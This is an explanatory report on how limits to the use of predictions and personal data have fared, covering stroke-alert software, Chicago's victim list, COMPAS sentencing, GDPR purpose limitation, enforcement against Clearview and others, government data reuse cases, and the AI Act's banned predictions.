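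The accuracy study, *Real-World Performance of Large Vessel Occlusion…* (Kunst, Gupta and colleagues, 2023), tested two of the programs on consecutive emergency stroke scans, one program at each of two hospitals. The table gives the main results, where sensitivity is the share of blockages that the software flagged.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity stated by the manufacturer | 97% | 87.8% |
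| Measured sensitivity, largest arteries only | 85.3% | 90.7% |
| With the next branches of the middle cerebral artery | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| With all the vessel segments studied | 59.9% | 59.4% |
| Scans for which the software gave no result | 79 of 704 | 20 of 642 |

In the largest arteries, one program did worse than its manufacturer had reported and the other did slightly better. The low figures lower in the table come from smaller or different vessels, which such programs may not be designed to check. One manufacturer did not say which vessels its figure covered. A doctor who doesn't know which vessels a program checks cannot tell what the absence of an alert means.

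Suppose that 100 of 1,000 stroke scans show a blockage, and that the software flags 60% of those and 8% of the others. It sends 60 correct alerts and 72 false ones, so a doctor who treated every alert as a diagnosis would be wrong more than half the time. Of the 868 scans without an alert, 40 show a blockage. A doctor who treated the absence of an alert as an all-clear would be right about 95% of the time, often enough to come to trust it, but would miss 40 of the 100 blockages. If a radiologist reads every scan, those 40 errors cause only delays.

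Other studies report better results. *Diagnostic Test Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Large Vessel Occlusion* combined 11 studies and found an average sensitivity of 87%, although the studies differed widely. *Commercial AI Model Diagnostic Accuracy for Intracranial Large- and Medium-Vessel Occlusion* (Andersson, Hansen and Wassélius, 2026) tested a model that found blockages radiologists had missed in 42 examinations, about 15 in every 1,000. The model raised only 11 false alarms, and its overall performance did not differ significantly from the radiologists'.

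Trusting such a model is more reasonable than trusting the programs at the two hospitals, but it still doesn't justify skipping the radiologist. If the model found blockages that radiologists missed but was no better overall, the radiologists presumably caught many that it missed, so patients benefit most when both examine the scan.

### What manufacturers tell users

Users can respect a limit only if they know what it is. In the European Union, the maker of a medical device must state its intended use. *How AI should be used in radiology* (van Leeuwen, Hedderich and colleagues, 2024) checked the statements for 139 AI products for six items: the medical condition, the part of the body, the patients, the users, the setting and the way the product works. It found 132 of the statements incomplete. Only 29 described the intended patients, and only 24 described the setting.

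The test was strict because a statement failed if it lacked any one of the six items. Triage products did better than most on the points that matter for the stroke software. The statements for all 18 explained how the product worked, and 17 named the intended users, but only three described the setting. The manufacturers supplied the statements, and some may have sent shortened versions. The study did not measure whether anyone misused a product.

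More troubling, 13 statements had disclaimers that contradicted the product's claims. One program lists suspected findings on a chest X-ray and marks where they are, but according to its statement, it is not a diagnostic device and should not be used to help decide how to manage the patient. It is hard to see how a doctor could use the list while obeying that. Such a disclaimer may help the manufacturer in a lawsuit, but it gives the user no workable instruction.

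### Chicago's list of likely victims

In March 2013 the Chicago police sent their district commanders the Strategic Subject List, which named 426 people at high risk of being killed. Its stated purpose was to prevent gun violence, but it came with almost no instructions for using it. The model scored individuals, unlike software that predicts where crime will happen. For each person, it counted how often police had arrested them together with someone who later became a homicide victim, or with an associate of such a victim.

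Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, evaluated the pilot for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. They interviewed commanders or their deputies in all 22 districts and observed 48 presentations at the department's management meetings. Commanders received no specific guidance on how to help the people on the list, and more than two thirds of the presentations did not mention the list. Most districts just told officers to contact the people listed. Senior officers sometimes suggested that districts look for ways to detain them for longer, which was even further from prevention. Only one district tried a formal preventive measure, in which a commander visited people on the list with an organisation that coordinates services for former offenders.

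The police refused to choose names at random, so the researchers built a comparison group. They could do this because many people with scores similar to those of the listed people were not on the list. The department had planned to give each district its own top 20 instead of listing the highest scores in the city, and headquarters staff then changed some of the names. Saunders and colleagues drew the comparison group from 17,754 people with at least one link to a homicide victim, giving the most weight to those who resembled the listed people in age, sex, race, arrest history and risk score. The listed people still had higher scores on average, so the researchers adjusted for the difference statistically.

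Over the next year, the study found no detectable difference between people on the list and the comparison group in how likely they were to be killed or shot. Homicides in the city fell after the list came out, but they had been falling just as clearly in the months before. People on the list were about 50% more likely than the comparison group to have a contact recorded by police, and 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting.

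That last figure is weak evidence by itself. It is based on only nine arrested people from the list and five from the comparison group, and the uncertainty Saunders and colleagues report implies a range of about 1.2 to 6.7. It was also the only significant result among five outcomes, so chance could explain it. People on the list may also have been more likely to be arrested for reasons the adjustment did not account for.

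The police department's own account is better evidence that the use had changed. Officials told the researchers that after a shooting, officers looked at people on the list as possible suspects. The model had estimated who might become a victim, and its first version did not distinguish people who were dangerous from people who were in danger. (A later version showed each person's risk factors, to help officers choose a suitable response.)

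The change matters because errors do much more harm in the new use. Three of the 426 people on the list were killed in the following year, so more than 99% were not. If the police had offered help to everyone on the list, most wouldn't have needed it, which does little harm, but treating hundreds of people as possible suspects because of whom they were once arrested with can harm them a lot.

### COMPAS at sentencing

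COMPAS is a program that scores offenders from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing further crimes. The company Northpointe designed it to help prison and probation departments decide where to place people, how to supervise them and what treatment to offer. In 2012 Wisconsin's Department of Corrections adopted COMPAS statewide, and its staff attached the results to the reports that judges read before sentencing.

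The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) describes a case in which a judge used COMPAS scores in sentencing. Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high on all three of its risk scales. The report to the judge cautioned that the scores were "not intended to determine the severity of the sentence" or whether to imprison someone. The prosecutor nevertheless told the judge that the scores were factors in choosing a sentence. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision, and the risk assessment, which suggested he was "extremely high risk to re-offend".

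The judge had the warning and the score in the same report, and still used the score in deciding against probation. Loomis appealed, arguing among other things that he had a right to an individualized sentence, whereas the score came from comparing him with a group. The report had stated that COMPAS predicts what people with a similar history tend to do, not whether a particular offender will reoffend.

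The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but set limits for future cases. Judges may not use the scores to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison someone. They may consider the scores when deciding whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision, but the scores may not determine the answer, and judges must explain which other factors support the sentence. Each report must also carry warnings, including that the method is a trade secret, that nobody has validated it for Wisconsin's population, and that some studies have raised concerns that it rates minority offenders as too risky.

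These limits are hard to apply because a judge who decides that someone cannot live safely in the community will usually send that person to prison. A judge can also nearly always name other factors, such as the crime and the offender's record. The judge in Loomis's case said afterwards that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, but neither Loomis nor the higher court could test that claim. The legal scholar Christopher Slobogin said in ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* that, other things being equal, a high score will make prison more likely whatever the instructions are.

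### Whether warnings change decisions

*Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* tested the court's warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience, who decided whether to grant bail in 50 real past cases. Those who saw the warnings changed their estimates of how likely defendants were to reoffend, and their confidence in those estimates, but made essentially the same bail decisions. Simpler language did not help, nor did telling people that the machine's predictions were not very accurate.

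Only the combination of strong graphical warnings, feedback and payment for correct answers made participants follow the machine's advice less. But this made matters worse, because they disregarded the advice more often when it was closer to the truth. A general warning encourages suspicion without identifying which predictions are wrong.

Judges have more training than these participants and have to give reasons in public, so they may respond differently. They also handle many cases quickly. The most direct test would be to compare Wisconsin judges' sentences before and after the ruling, but nobody seems to have done this.

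There is better evidence that judges respond to how an institution presents a prediction. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*, a report on bail decisions in Kentucky, judges decided differently once they received a recommended action as well as a prediction, even when the prediction was unchanged. Incentives may have a similar effect. In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi found that members of the public followed a machine's advice more when they were rewarded for following it, but not when they were rewarded for being right. A judge who expects criticism for releasing someone with a high score is also under pressure to follow the prediction, and a printed caution does not relieve that pressure.

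### Limits that held

Limits that held in everyday use are harder to document, partly because a rule that everyone obeys produces no incident to investigate. In one example from outside AI, US military investigators use lie detector tests, but a military rule of evidence keeps the results out of courts-martial. The Supreme Court upheld that rule in *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), after a military judge refused to let an airman present a test result in his favour. A judge can enforce the rule by keeping the result from the people who decide on guilt.

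The FDA continues to treat different kinds of radiology software separately. In October 2025, it received a petition on behalf of Harrison.ai asking it to let manufacturers with an earlier clearance sell certain new products without review, including software that triages, detects or diagnoses disease. The FDA refused in April 2026, according to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. A company that has shown its software can detect something suspicious must therefore still provide separate evidence before selling software that diagnoses it.

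The agency's reasons also apply to the stroke alerts. Harrison.ai argued in its petition that radiologists would readily notice if a product became less safe or effective. The FDA replied that doctors may not learn whether the software was right about a patient until after a misdiagnosis. With a suspicious mammogram, for instance, they often need a biopsy to find out. The FDA also reported that over several years it had put every application in one product category on hold, at least partly because of problems with performance tests, although many of the applicants already had clearance for similar software.

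However, this limit controls what manufacturers sell, not what doctors do with an alert. The FDA can see what a company is selling, and the company has to submit evidence and wait for permission, but doctors need no permission to act on an alert, and the FDA has no routine way of knowing whether a radiologist had read the scan before they acted. The American College of Radiology (2026) asked the FDA, if it granted the petition, to extend control partly into hospitals by requiring manufacturers to sell the exempted products only to sites with a training programme, where the main users could interpret the images without the software.

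Under the polygraph rule and the FDA's review, someone other than the user can withhold the result or the product before anyone acts on it. In the stroke, Chicago and COMPAS cases, the prediction had already reached people who wanted it for another decision, and only a label or a stated purpose discouraged them from using it that way. Nobody had to approve the new use, and it left little trace.

Wisconsin could enforce its limit as the military courts do, by having staff calculate COMPAS scores only after sentencing, when supervision and treatment begin. Judges would then lose a tool that the state's Supreme Court wants them to have for keeping low-risk offenders out of prison. Chicago could have given its list to an organisation that offers services and kept it from detectives, although the police would still have held the arrest records it was based on. The stroke software is the hardest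 case, because the doctors who might misread an alert also need it within minutes. Withholding the alert until a radiologist has read the scan would defeat its purpose. The app could instead mark each result as unconfirmed until a radiologist signs it, and record any treatment that begins before then. Doctors could still act on an unconfirmed alert, but the hospital would know how often they did.

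## Purpose limits on personal data and how they have been enforced

Officials in Chicago and Wisconsin could use a prediction for a new purpose without asking anyone outside their institutions. Data protection law is supposed to prevent this through purpose limitation, the rule against using data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. The hospital's risk scores are personal data, so the rule covers them as well as the medical records used to produce them.

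### From the 1973 report to the GDPR

Histories of purpose limits usually start with *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, a 1973 report by an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. The report proposed five "fair information practices", one of which was that people must be able to stop an organisation from reusing their information for a new purpose without their consent. Congress put a weaker version of this rule into the Privacy Act of 1974, which binds federal agencies but lets them disclose records for a "routine use" compatible with the original purpose.

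In 1980 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted privacy guidelines that asked organisations to state their purposes for personal data by the time they collected it. Later uses had to be compatible with those purposes, unless the person consented or the use had "the authority of law". The exception for legal authority has allowed governments to override the principle from the start.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, keeps this structure. Under Article 5(1)(b), organisations must collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not process it further in ways incompatible with those purposes. *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR* (Funta and Kohlenz, 2026) treats this as two questions, whether the new purpose differs from the old one and, if so, whether the two are compatible. Article 6(4) lists five factors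 for answering the second question. The table applies these factors to two new uses of Maria's data.

| Factor | Planning how many nurses her ward needs | Selling her risk score to an insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the old and new purposes | Close, since both concern care on the ward | Weak |
| Context in which the hospital got the data | Patients expect a hospital to plan its staffing | She spoke to her doctors in confidence |
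| Kind of data | Health data, which needs special protection | The same |
| Consequences for her | Few | She could lose her cover |
| Safeguards | The hospital can replace names with codes | The insurer needs her name |

The hospital normally makes this assessment itself, without approval, so a regulator may see it only after a complaint. The test is also fairly flexible. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on Digi, a Hungarian internet provider that had copied customers' data into a test database after a technical fault. The court held that fixing errors could be compatible with the original purpose, because customers had signed up for a working service. But Digi could not keep the copy once it had finished the tests.

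Machine learning often uses personal data for several new purposes. Funta and Kohlenz argue that if a shop collected addresses to deliver parcels and then trains a program on them to recommend products, its purpose has changed even though the data is the same. Training a model, validating it and applying it to customers may each need a separate assessment. Funta and Kohlenz also doubt that "machine learning" is specific enough to count as a stated purpose, since customers could not foresee from it what the shop would do.

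The GDPR makes two large exceptions to the test. The first covers research and statistics, which count as compatible with any original purpose if the organisation uses suitable safeguards. An explanatory recital adds that statistical results must be aggregate and must not be used to support decisions about a particular person. The hospital's rule, which allows ward averages but not individual scores, draws the same distinction. The second exception covers incompatible uses authorised by a national or EU law, if that law is necessary and proportionate to an aim such as public security or crime prevention. Under such a law, a ministry could order the hospital to hand over every score.

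### Why anonymous data and many models are exempt

The GDPR covers only information about people whom someone could reasonably identify. If a hospital publishes an average that reveals no patient's score, that average is anonymous, and the GDPR's purpose limit does not apply to it. An insurer that refuses to cover an applicant because the average shows that people like her have a 30% chance of dying has therefore not breached any limit on the patients' records, but it still needs a lawful basis for using what it knows about her.

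A trained model can be exempt for the same reason. Suppose the hospital's model consists of ten weights calculated from the records of 50,000 patients. Nobody could recover a patient's record from ten numbers, so the hospital could sell the model to the insurer even if the patients had agreed only to research on better treatment. When the insurer runs the model on Maria's record, the GDPR applies again, but to the insurer's purposes rather than the purposes for which the hospital collected the training data.

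Regulators have disagreed about whether larger models, which may memorise parts of their training data, contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in July 2024 that a large language model does not store personal data. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's national regulators sit, took a stricter view. Under its opinion, a model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract personal data from it or obtain that data through queries. Attacks that test whether a record was in the training data are therefore relevant legal evidence, and the results for language models suggest that whether a model counts as anonymous will differ from model to model.

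The EDPB's opinion also considers models that a developer trained unlawfully but that are anonymous. A regulator can punish the developer for the training and may order it to erase the model. If the regulator does not order erasure, the earlier breach should not affect the model's later use, because the GDPR no longer applies. Some legal scholars have therefore proposed applying purpose limits to models themselves.

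### What companies paid and whether they stopped

The United States has no general law that limits companies to using personal data for the purpose they collected it for. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act when a company deceives its users, for example by asking for data for one reason and using it for another. The table compares the FTC's best-known cases with two European fines on Clearview AI, a US company that collects photos of faces from the internet and sells police a tool for searching them.

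| Case | Use of the data | Penalty | Paid? | Did the practice stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2019 | Phone numbers given for account security, used to target adverts | $5 billion, for this and other breaches | Yes | Yes |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Photos stored in an app, used to develop face recognition | Deletion of photos and models | No fine | The company had already closed the app |
| Twitter, 2022 | Phone numbers and email addresses given for security, used to target adverts | $150 million | Yes | Yes, in 2019 |
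| Clearview, Italy, 2022 | Public photos, used for face recognition | €20 million | Not by April 2025 | Not by April 2025 |
| Clearview, Netherlands, 2024 | The same | €30.5 million | Not by mid-2025 | Clearview denied that EU law applied to it |

Facebook and Twitter asked users for phone numbers to protect their accounts, for example by texting a code at login, then let advertisers reach those users by matching the numbers against their own customer lists. Twitter did this from 2013 to 2019, when more than 140 million people gave it a phone number or email address, so its penalty came to about one dollar per person. Facebook's $5 billion penalty was a record, but the case was mostly about other matters, such as apps collecting data about users' friends. The settlement bans Facebook from advertising with phone numbers it collected for security.

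The FTC could demand these sums only because each company had broken an earlier FTC order, from 2012 for Facebook and 2011 for Twitter. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, so Everalbum, which had no earlier order, paid nothing. Relying on deception also limits what the FTC can prevent. If Twitter had told users plainly that it would also use their phone numbers for advertising, the FTC would have had no false statement to challenge.

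Deletion orders go further than fines because they take away what the company gained. Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever and used millions of faces from its users' pictures to develop face recognition, which it sold to businesses. The FTC ordered it to delete the models, as well as the photos of users who had closed their accounts. By then the company was called Paravision, and it said its newest model did not use the photos. The order therefore removed an old model but did not end the company's face recognition business. In 2022 the FTC imposed a similar order and a $1.5 million penalty on WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over an app that had collected children's data without their parents' consent. Companies report their compliance with such orders to the FTC, and outsiders can rarely check it.

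### Clearview and the limits of European fines

The Dutch fine is the largest of four that EU regulators have imposed on Clearview, which total about €90 million. According to the summary in EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*, the company had no legal basis for processing the photos, used biometric data unlawfully, failed to inform people and ignored two requests for access. The summary does not list a breach of purpose limitation, though the fine is often cited as a victory for that principle. The Italian regulator did find such a breach, among several violations, according to EDPB's *Facial recognition*. People had put their pictures online for friends or colleagues to see, and Clearview used them to make a search tool for police.

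These penalties seem to have cost Clearview little. Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* reported that by April 2025 the company had neither paid the Italian fine nor removed the data, and that the regulator was asking the FTC for help just to notify the company officially. France added a further penalty in 2023 after Clearview ignored its first (Fortune, 2024). The Dutch fine is final because Clearview never objected to it and so lost the right to appeal, according to JURIST's *Netherlands data protection authority fines US AI company 30.5M euros* (2024). But an August 2025 update to Werner's *Dutch DPA Fines Clearview AI €30.5 Million for Illegal Data Collection* (2024) said that the company had still not paid it and that a further penalty of €5.1 million was building up.

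Clearview's lawyer argued that the GDPR does not apply to a company with no office or customers in the EU (Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog Over ‘Illegal Database’* (2024)). The regulators reject this because the photos show people in Europe, but Clearview has no assets there for them to seize. In the United States, however, Clearview settled a lawsuit under an Illinois law on biometric data in 2022 by agreeing to stop selling access to its database to most private companies in the country. The Illinois court had jurisdiction over Clearview and could enforce the agreement.

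European regulators have had more success with small local cases, where the breach of purpose is also easier to see. Belgium's first GDPR fine, in 2019, was €2,000 for a mayor who had received residents' email addresses through a planning matter and used them to send election messages.

There seems to be no published count of how often regulators punish breaches of purpose limitation. The GDPR Enforcement Tracker, a public database, lists 3,059 fines and the articles each company broke. But it classifies the Italian decision on Clearview under "general data processing principles", a category that also includes breaches of transparency and storage rules. Searching the entries for Article 5(1)(b) would return many cases like Clearview's, in which purpose limitation was one of several breaches and may not have affected the size of the fine. It would also miss warnings and orders issued without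 a fine.

### When governments find a new use

A company that reuses personal data in breach of a purpose limit risks enforcement, but a government may be able to change the limit. The table shows what happened to the limit in five cases.

| Data | New use | What happened to the rule | What restored a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's TraceTogether app | A murder investigation | Police used an existing power despite ministers' promises | A new law, which still allowed some police access |
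| Germany's Luca app | A search for witnesses | Officials broke it | Prosecutors stopped using the data and apologised |
| The EU's asylum fingerprints (Eurodac) | Police searches | Lawmakers changed it openly | Nothing, though the law set conditions |
| US tax records | Immigration enforcement | The government reinterpreted it, then broke it | Court orders, in part |
| US Medicaid records | Immigration enforcement | The government changed its policy, then broke a court order | Court orders, in part |

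Singapore's TraceTogether app recorded which phones had been near each other, so that health officials could warn people exposed to Covid-19. In 2020, ministers promised to use the data only for this purpose. In January 2021, when nearly 80% of residents were using the app or an equivalent token, a minister told parliament that police could obtain the data under the general law on criminal investigations. They had already done so in a murder case. After a public outcry, parliament passed a law in February that made misuse of the data punishable by up to two years in prison. The law was still looser than the ministers' promise, because it let police use the data to investigate seven kinds of serious crime.

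The Luca app, which guests used to check in at restaurants, had stronger technical protection. It encrypted their contact details so that a health office could read them only if the restaurant also released them. In November 2021, a man had a fatal fall after leaving a restaurant in Mainz. At the request of police, the local health office simulated an infection, the restaurant released the data, and police contacted 21 guests as possible witnesses. German law allowed the data to be used only for contact tracing, and prosecutors later admitted that they had no legal basis for using it. The encryption would have stopped an outsider from reading the data, but the system had no way to check whether an infection was real.

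### Laws that kept the police out

In May 2020, a month after Australia released its COVIDSafe tracing app, parliament made it a crime to use the app's data for anything but contact tracing, punishable by up to five years in prison. The law expressly overrode other powers to demand information, including those of the police. No case of police use came to light before the government shut the app down in 2022. However, there was little temptation to use the data for other purposes, since the app had found very few contacts that health workers had missed.

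Western Australia had no such law for its separate check-in app, SafeWA. Police there obtained the app's data in two investigations, including one into the murder of a motorcycle gang leader. The state parliament banned the practice in June 2021.

Germany's motorway toll for lorries is an older test of purpose limits. Its cameras and on-board devices record where lorries travel, and police had good reason to want that data. In 2003 a court let investigators seize some of it, although the toll law limited how the data could be used. Parliament then amended the law to say that nobody may transfer, use or seize the data under any other law, and in 2006 a court in Magdeburg refused prosecutors access because of that wording.

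The Australian and German laws both name the other powers they override. Singapore's ministers had given a promise that sounded sincere, but it could not override the country's criminal procedure code.

### Eurodac

A legislature can lawfully end a purpose limit, as the EU did with Eurodac. The database began operating in 2003 to hold asylum seekers' fingerprints, so that EU countries could work out which country was responsible for an asylum application. In 2013 the EU adopted a regulation that opened it to national police forces and Europol, the EU's police agency, from July 2015. Police may search it only to investigate terrorism or other serious crimes. They must first check certain other databases, have reasonable grounds in the specific case and get approval from a separate authority.

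Lawmakers made the change despite objections in 2012 from the European Data Protection Supervisor, who advises the EU on privacy. The Supervisor had argued that the existence of data does not justify a new use of it, and that the change singled out a vulnerable group. A further regulation, adopted in 2024 and applicable from June 2026, adds facial images, lowers the minimum age from 14 to 6 and makes controlling irregular migration one of the database's purposes.

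Lawmakers debated each change in public, but most of the people affected were foreigners who could not vote. Those who gave their fingerprints in 2003 could not have known that police would search the database twelve years later.

### US tax records

In 1976, after President Nixon's administration had misused tax records, Congress barred the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from sharing them with other agencies except under strict conditions. One exception, section 6103(i)(2) of the tax code, covers criminal investigations unrelated to tax. The requesting agency must supply the taxpayer's name and address, and the IRS may disclose the information only to officials "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation.

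In 2025 the IRS agreed to use this exception for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). ICE asked for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people. The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) describes how the IRS handled the request. For most of the people it identified, a computer checked only whether the name and tax number ICE supplied matched a taxpayer. ICE's file also had an address field, but the IRS accepted any five- or nine-digit number that could be a ZIP code, and some entries read "Unknown Address". The IRS released 47,289 addresses, about 4% of those requested, to a single ICE employee.

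The federal appeals court in Washington has issued two rulings that concern different questions, though they appear to conflict. In February 2026 the court refused to block the agreement itself. Edwards (2026), who wrote the opinion, concluded that the statute's text allows the IRS to disclose addresses in response to a proper request. The plaintiffs had argued that Congress never meant the exception to be used for addresses alone on such a scale, and that the IRS had previously read it more narrowly. The court set both arguments aside because it considered the text clear enough.

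On 8 September 2026 a different panel upheld an order against the procedure. It found that the IRS had probably broken the law by not requiring a real address and not limiting disclosure to people working on each investigation. When the government complained that this hindered law enforcement, Judge Cornelia Pillard called the complaint "a gripe with Congress, not the court" (Raymond, 2026, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*). FedScoop reported that the court also warned officials of "steep civil and criminal consequences" for deliberate unlawful disclosures.

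The statute worked here because it sets conditions that a court can check. A judge can easily see whether a request contained an address, but would have found it harder to decide whether deportation is compatible with collecting taxes. For the same reason, the ruling leaves ICE a way to get the data. The February ruling suggests that the IRS must answer if ICE supplies real addresses and names the officer working on each case. Doing this for a million people would be slow, so the conditions may still prevent mass transfers in practice.

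The September ruling also binds only the IRS, and ICE already had the 47,289 addresses. In February 2026, a federal court in Massachusetts forbade ICE and its parent department to view, copy or use them. The government appealed, and at the hearing on 7 October the judges repeatedly suggested that the government's reading of the exception could expose nearly anyone's tax returns, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*.

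### Medicaid records

The limit on data from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes, was weaker from the start. According to CHLPI (2026), a health law centre at Harvard, ICE issued a memo in 2013 promising not to use information from health coverage applications in immigration enforcement. The government's insurance website carried a similar message. ICE formally requested Medicaid data anyway in June 2025, and California and other states sued on 1 July.

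A federal judge in San Francisco, Vince Chhabria, blocked the transfers in August 2025 on the narrow ground that the agencies had changed their policy without the proper explanation US administrative law requires. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2025), the order was to end 14 days after the agencies completed "a reasoned decision-making process", unless the lawsuit ended first. The health department published the missing formal notice in November, according to Bloomberg Government's *HHS Details Intent to Share Medicaid Data With ICE Officials* (2025).

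In December, Chhabria let most of the plan go ahead. He ruled that sharing basic details such as addresses, phone numbers and dates of birth was "clearly authorized by law", according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal judge rules Trump administration can share illegal immigrants' Medicaid data*. The agencies could share these details only for people living in the country unlawfully, and could not share medical information. The 2013 promise had delayed the new use by about five months.

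The new order took effect on 6 January 2026. The next day, Medicaid officials sent ICE a dataset covering millions of people, including many who were in the country legally. Michigan Public's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026) reports that ICE then passed the data to Palantir, a company whose app shows immigration agents the addresses of people they may be able to deport. After the error came to light, the judge paused all the transfers in late May, and ICE was supposed to delete the file. In July the government admitted that Medicaid officials had sent the same file again by mistake. ICE deleted it and declared that nobody had used it for enforcement, but found a day later that half a dozen of its staff still had the January copy. An ICE official told the court that the agency could not be certain it had found every version.

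The states asked how the government knew that Palantir had deleted its copy. Officials replied that they had sent the data in a Microsoft Teams chat and had since removed it. They also produced a transcript in which ICE staff appeared to ask Palantir to delete the file. This is weak evidence, since removing a file from a chat does not delete copies that someone has already downloaded.

On 3 September 2026 Chhabria ruled that ICE may not have the data of immigrants with valid visas (Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*). He told the two sides to agree on protection for others in the country lawfully but temporarily. He was unsure how his order should apply to people who came as children and may stay under the DACA programme (Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data*).

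The case has protected citizens and lawful residents, but that protection depends on states that were willing to sue and a judge who kept checking. The order does not apply in states that did not join the lawsuit. The August order made the government announce the new use before it resumed, which gave patients a chance to learn of it. But the announcement came too late to be of much use to people who had already enrolled in Medicaid and given an address.

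### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that it presented as saving businesses €5 billion by 2029, according to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*. Three of the changes would affect purpose limitation:

- Information would not count as personal data for an organisation that has no reasonable means of identifying the people concerned, even if another organisation could. If the hospital sent coded records to an analytics company that had no key to the codes, the company might be free of purpose limitation altogether.
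- Reuse for research or statistics would count as compatible without any need to apply the five factors.
- Companies could more easily rely on their own "legitimate interest" as a legal basis for training and running AI systems with personal data.

On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that member states had agreed on their negotiating position. They rejected the proposed change to the GDPR's definition of personal data but would add new wording on pseudonymisation, which means replacing names with codes (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). They also want to make AI training easier (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), Rudl criticised the position for making data easier to use, often at the expense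 of privacy.

The member states still have to agree on a final text with the European Parliament, so the existing rules on personal data and further processing remain in force as of December 2026. The package could also make breaches harder to discover, because the Commission wants to let organisations refuse some requests from people who ask for their data for reasons other than data protection. An employee who cannot see what data an employer holds is unlikely to notice when it is put to a new use. Turki (2026), in *Digitaler Omnibus*, reports that researchers at the European Trade Union Institute expect the proposal to weaken employees' rights, and notes that Uber drivers have used such data requests to defend theirs.

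## Laws and contracts that forbid kinds of prediction

Purpose limitation applies to personal data, so it no longer applies once a company has turned the data into an anonymous statistic or model. Other rules forbid specific predictions. Under such a rule, an insurer could break the law by calculating a forbidden score even if it had obtained the model and the records lawfully.

### The predictions that the AI Act bans

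Article 5 of the EU's AI Act lists practices that have been illegal since 2 February 2025. Three are kinds of prediction, and others concern manipulation or the mass collection of face photos. The table summarises the three, based mostly on *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German network regulator, Bundesnetzagentur.

| Forbidden prediction | When the ban applies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
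| That a person will commit a crime | The prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits | Predictions about places, companies or administrative offences |
| A person's emotions | At work or in education, from biometric data such as voice or face | Medical and safety uses, customers, written text |
| Race, political opinions, union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | The system sorts individuals by their biometric data | Age and gender, and sorting a whole group without looking at individuals |

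The last row separates aggregate from individual-level outputs, but not always clearly. A camera system might classify every face in a crowd and report only the ethnic mix. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, the ban does not apply if the "purpose or outcome" is not to categorise individuals. The operator could argue that its purpose was to measure the overall mix, even though the system categorised each person to do so.

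### Predicting that someone will commit a crime

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) divide the ban on crime prediction, Article 5(1)(d), into three conditions. A system is illegal only if it meets all of them:

1. Someone sells the system, puts it into service for this purpose or uses it.
2. The system assesses the risk that a natural person will commit a criminal offence.
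3. The assessment rests solely on profiling, on the person's personality traits and characteristics, or on both. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone. Characteristics include nationality, number of children, level of debt and type of car.

One of the Commission's examples of a banned system is one that police use to predict terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, car and marital status. Another system, which the Commission considers likely to be illegal, rates children's risk of future violence partly by the risk scores of their siblings and friends. Chicago's list also scored people by their associates, but it predicted who would be killed. In the EU, such a list might fall outside the ban until officers used it to look for suspects.

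Software that scores streets or districts doesn't assess a particular person, so the Commission places it outside the ban, although patrols guided by such scores can harm residents. The ban can apply when a system uses a group prediction to assess an individual. The Commission considers the result a prediction about the person if software adds the crime rate around someone's home to their risk score, or compares them with a profile of typical offenders. An insurer does something similar when it applies the death rate of patients like Maria to her, but the Act classes risk assessment for life and health insurance as high-risk instead of banning it.

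This still leaves a gap, because police can stop someone based on software's prediction about a street, without any system having scored that person.

### How a system moves from banned to high-risk

The ban covers only assessments based "solely" on a profile, so developers can avoid it by also using other information. To prevent token additions, the Commission accepts only elements that are "real, substantial and meaningful", such as verifiable facts that police had already established.

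The Act exempts systems that support a human assessment, but only if that assessment already rests on objective facts directly linked to a criminal activity. For example, if police suspect two people of planning a robbery because they discussed buying guns in dark web chat groups, the police may use AI to combine the suspects' licence plate records with predictions about places. The exemption would not apply if the police had no such facts and an officer merely approved a computer-generated list of names.

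Courts have more freedom to use risk predictions. The Commission's examples of permitted uses include a judge consulting a risk tool before deciding whether to detain someone awaiting trial, even though the tool was trained on factors such as age group, income and employment. By the same reasoning, COMPAS would probably be legal in the EU.

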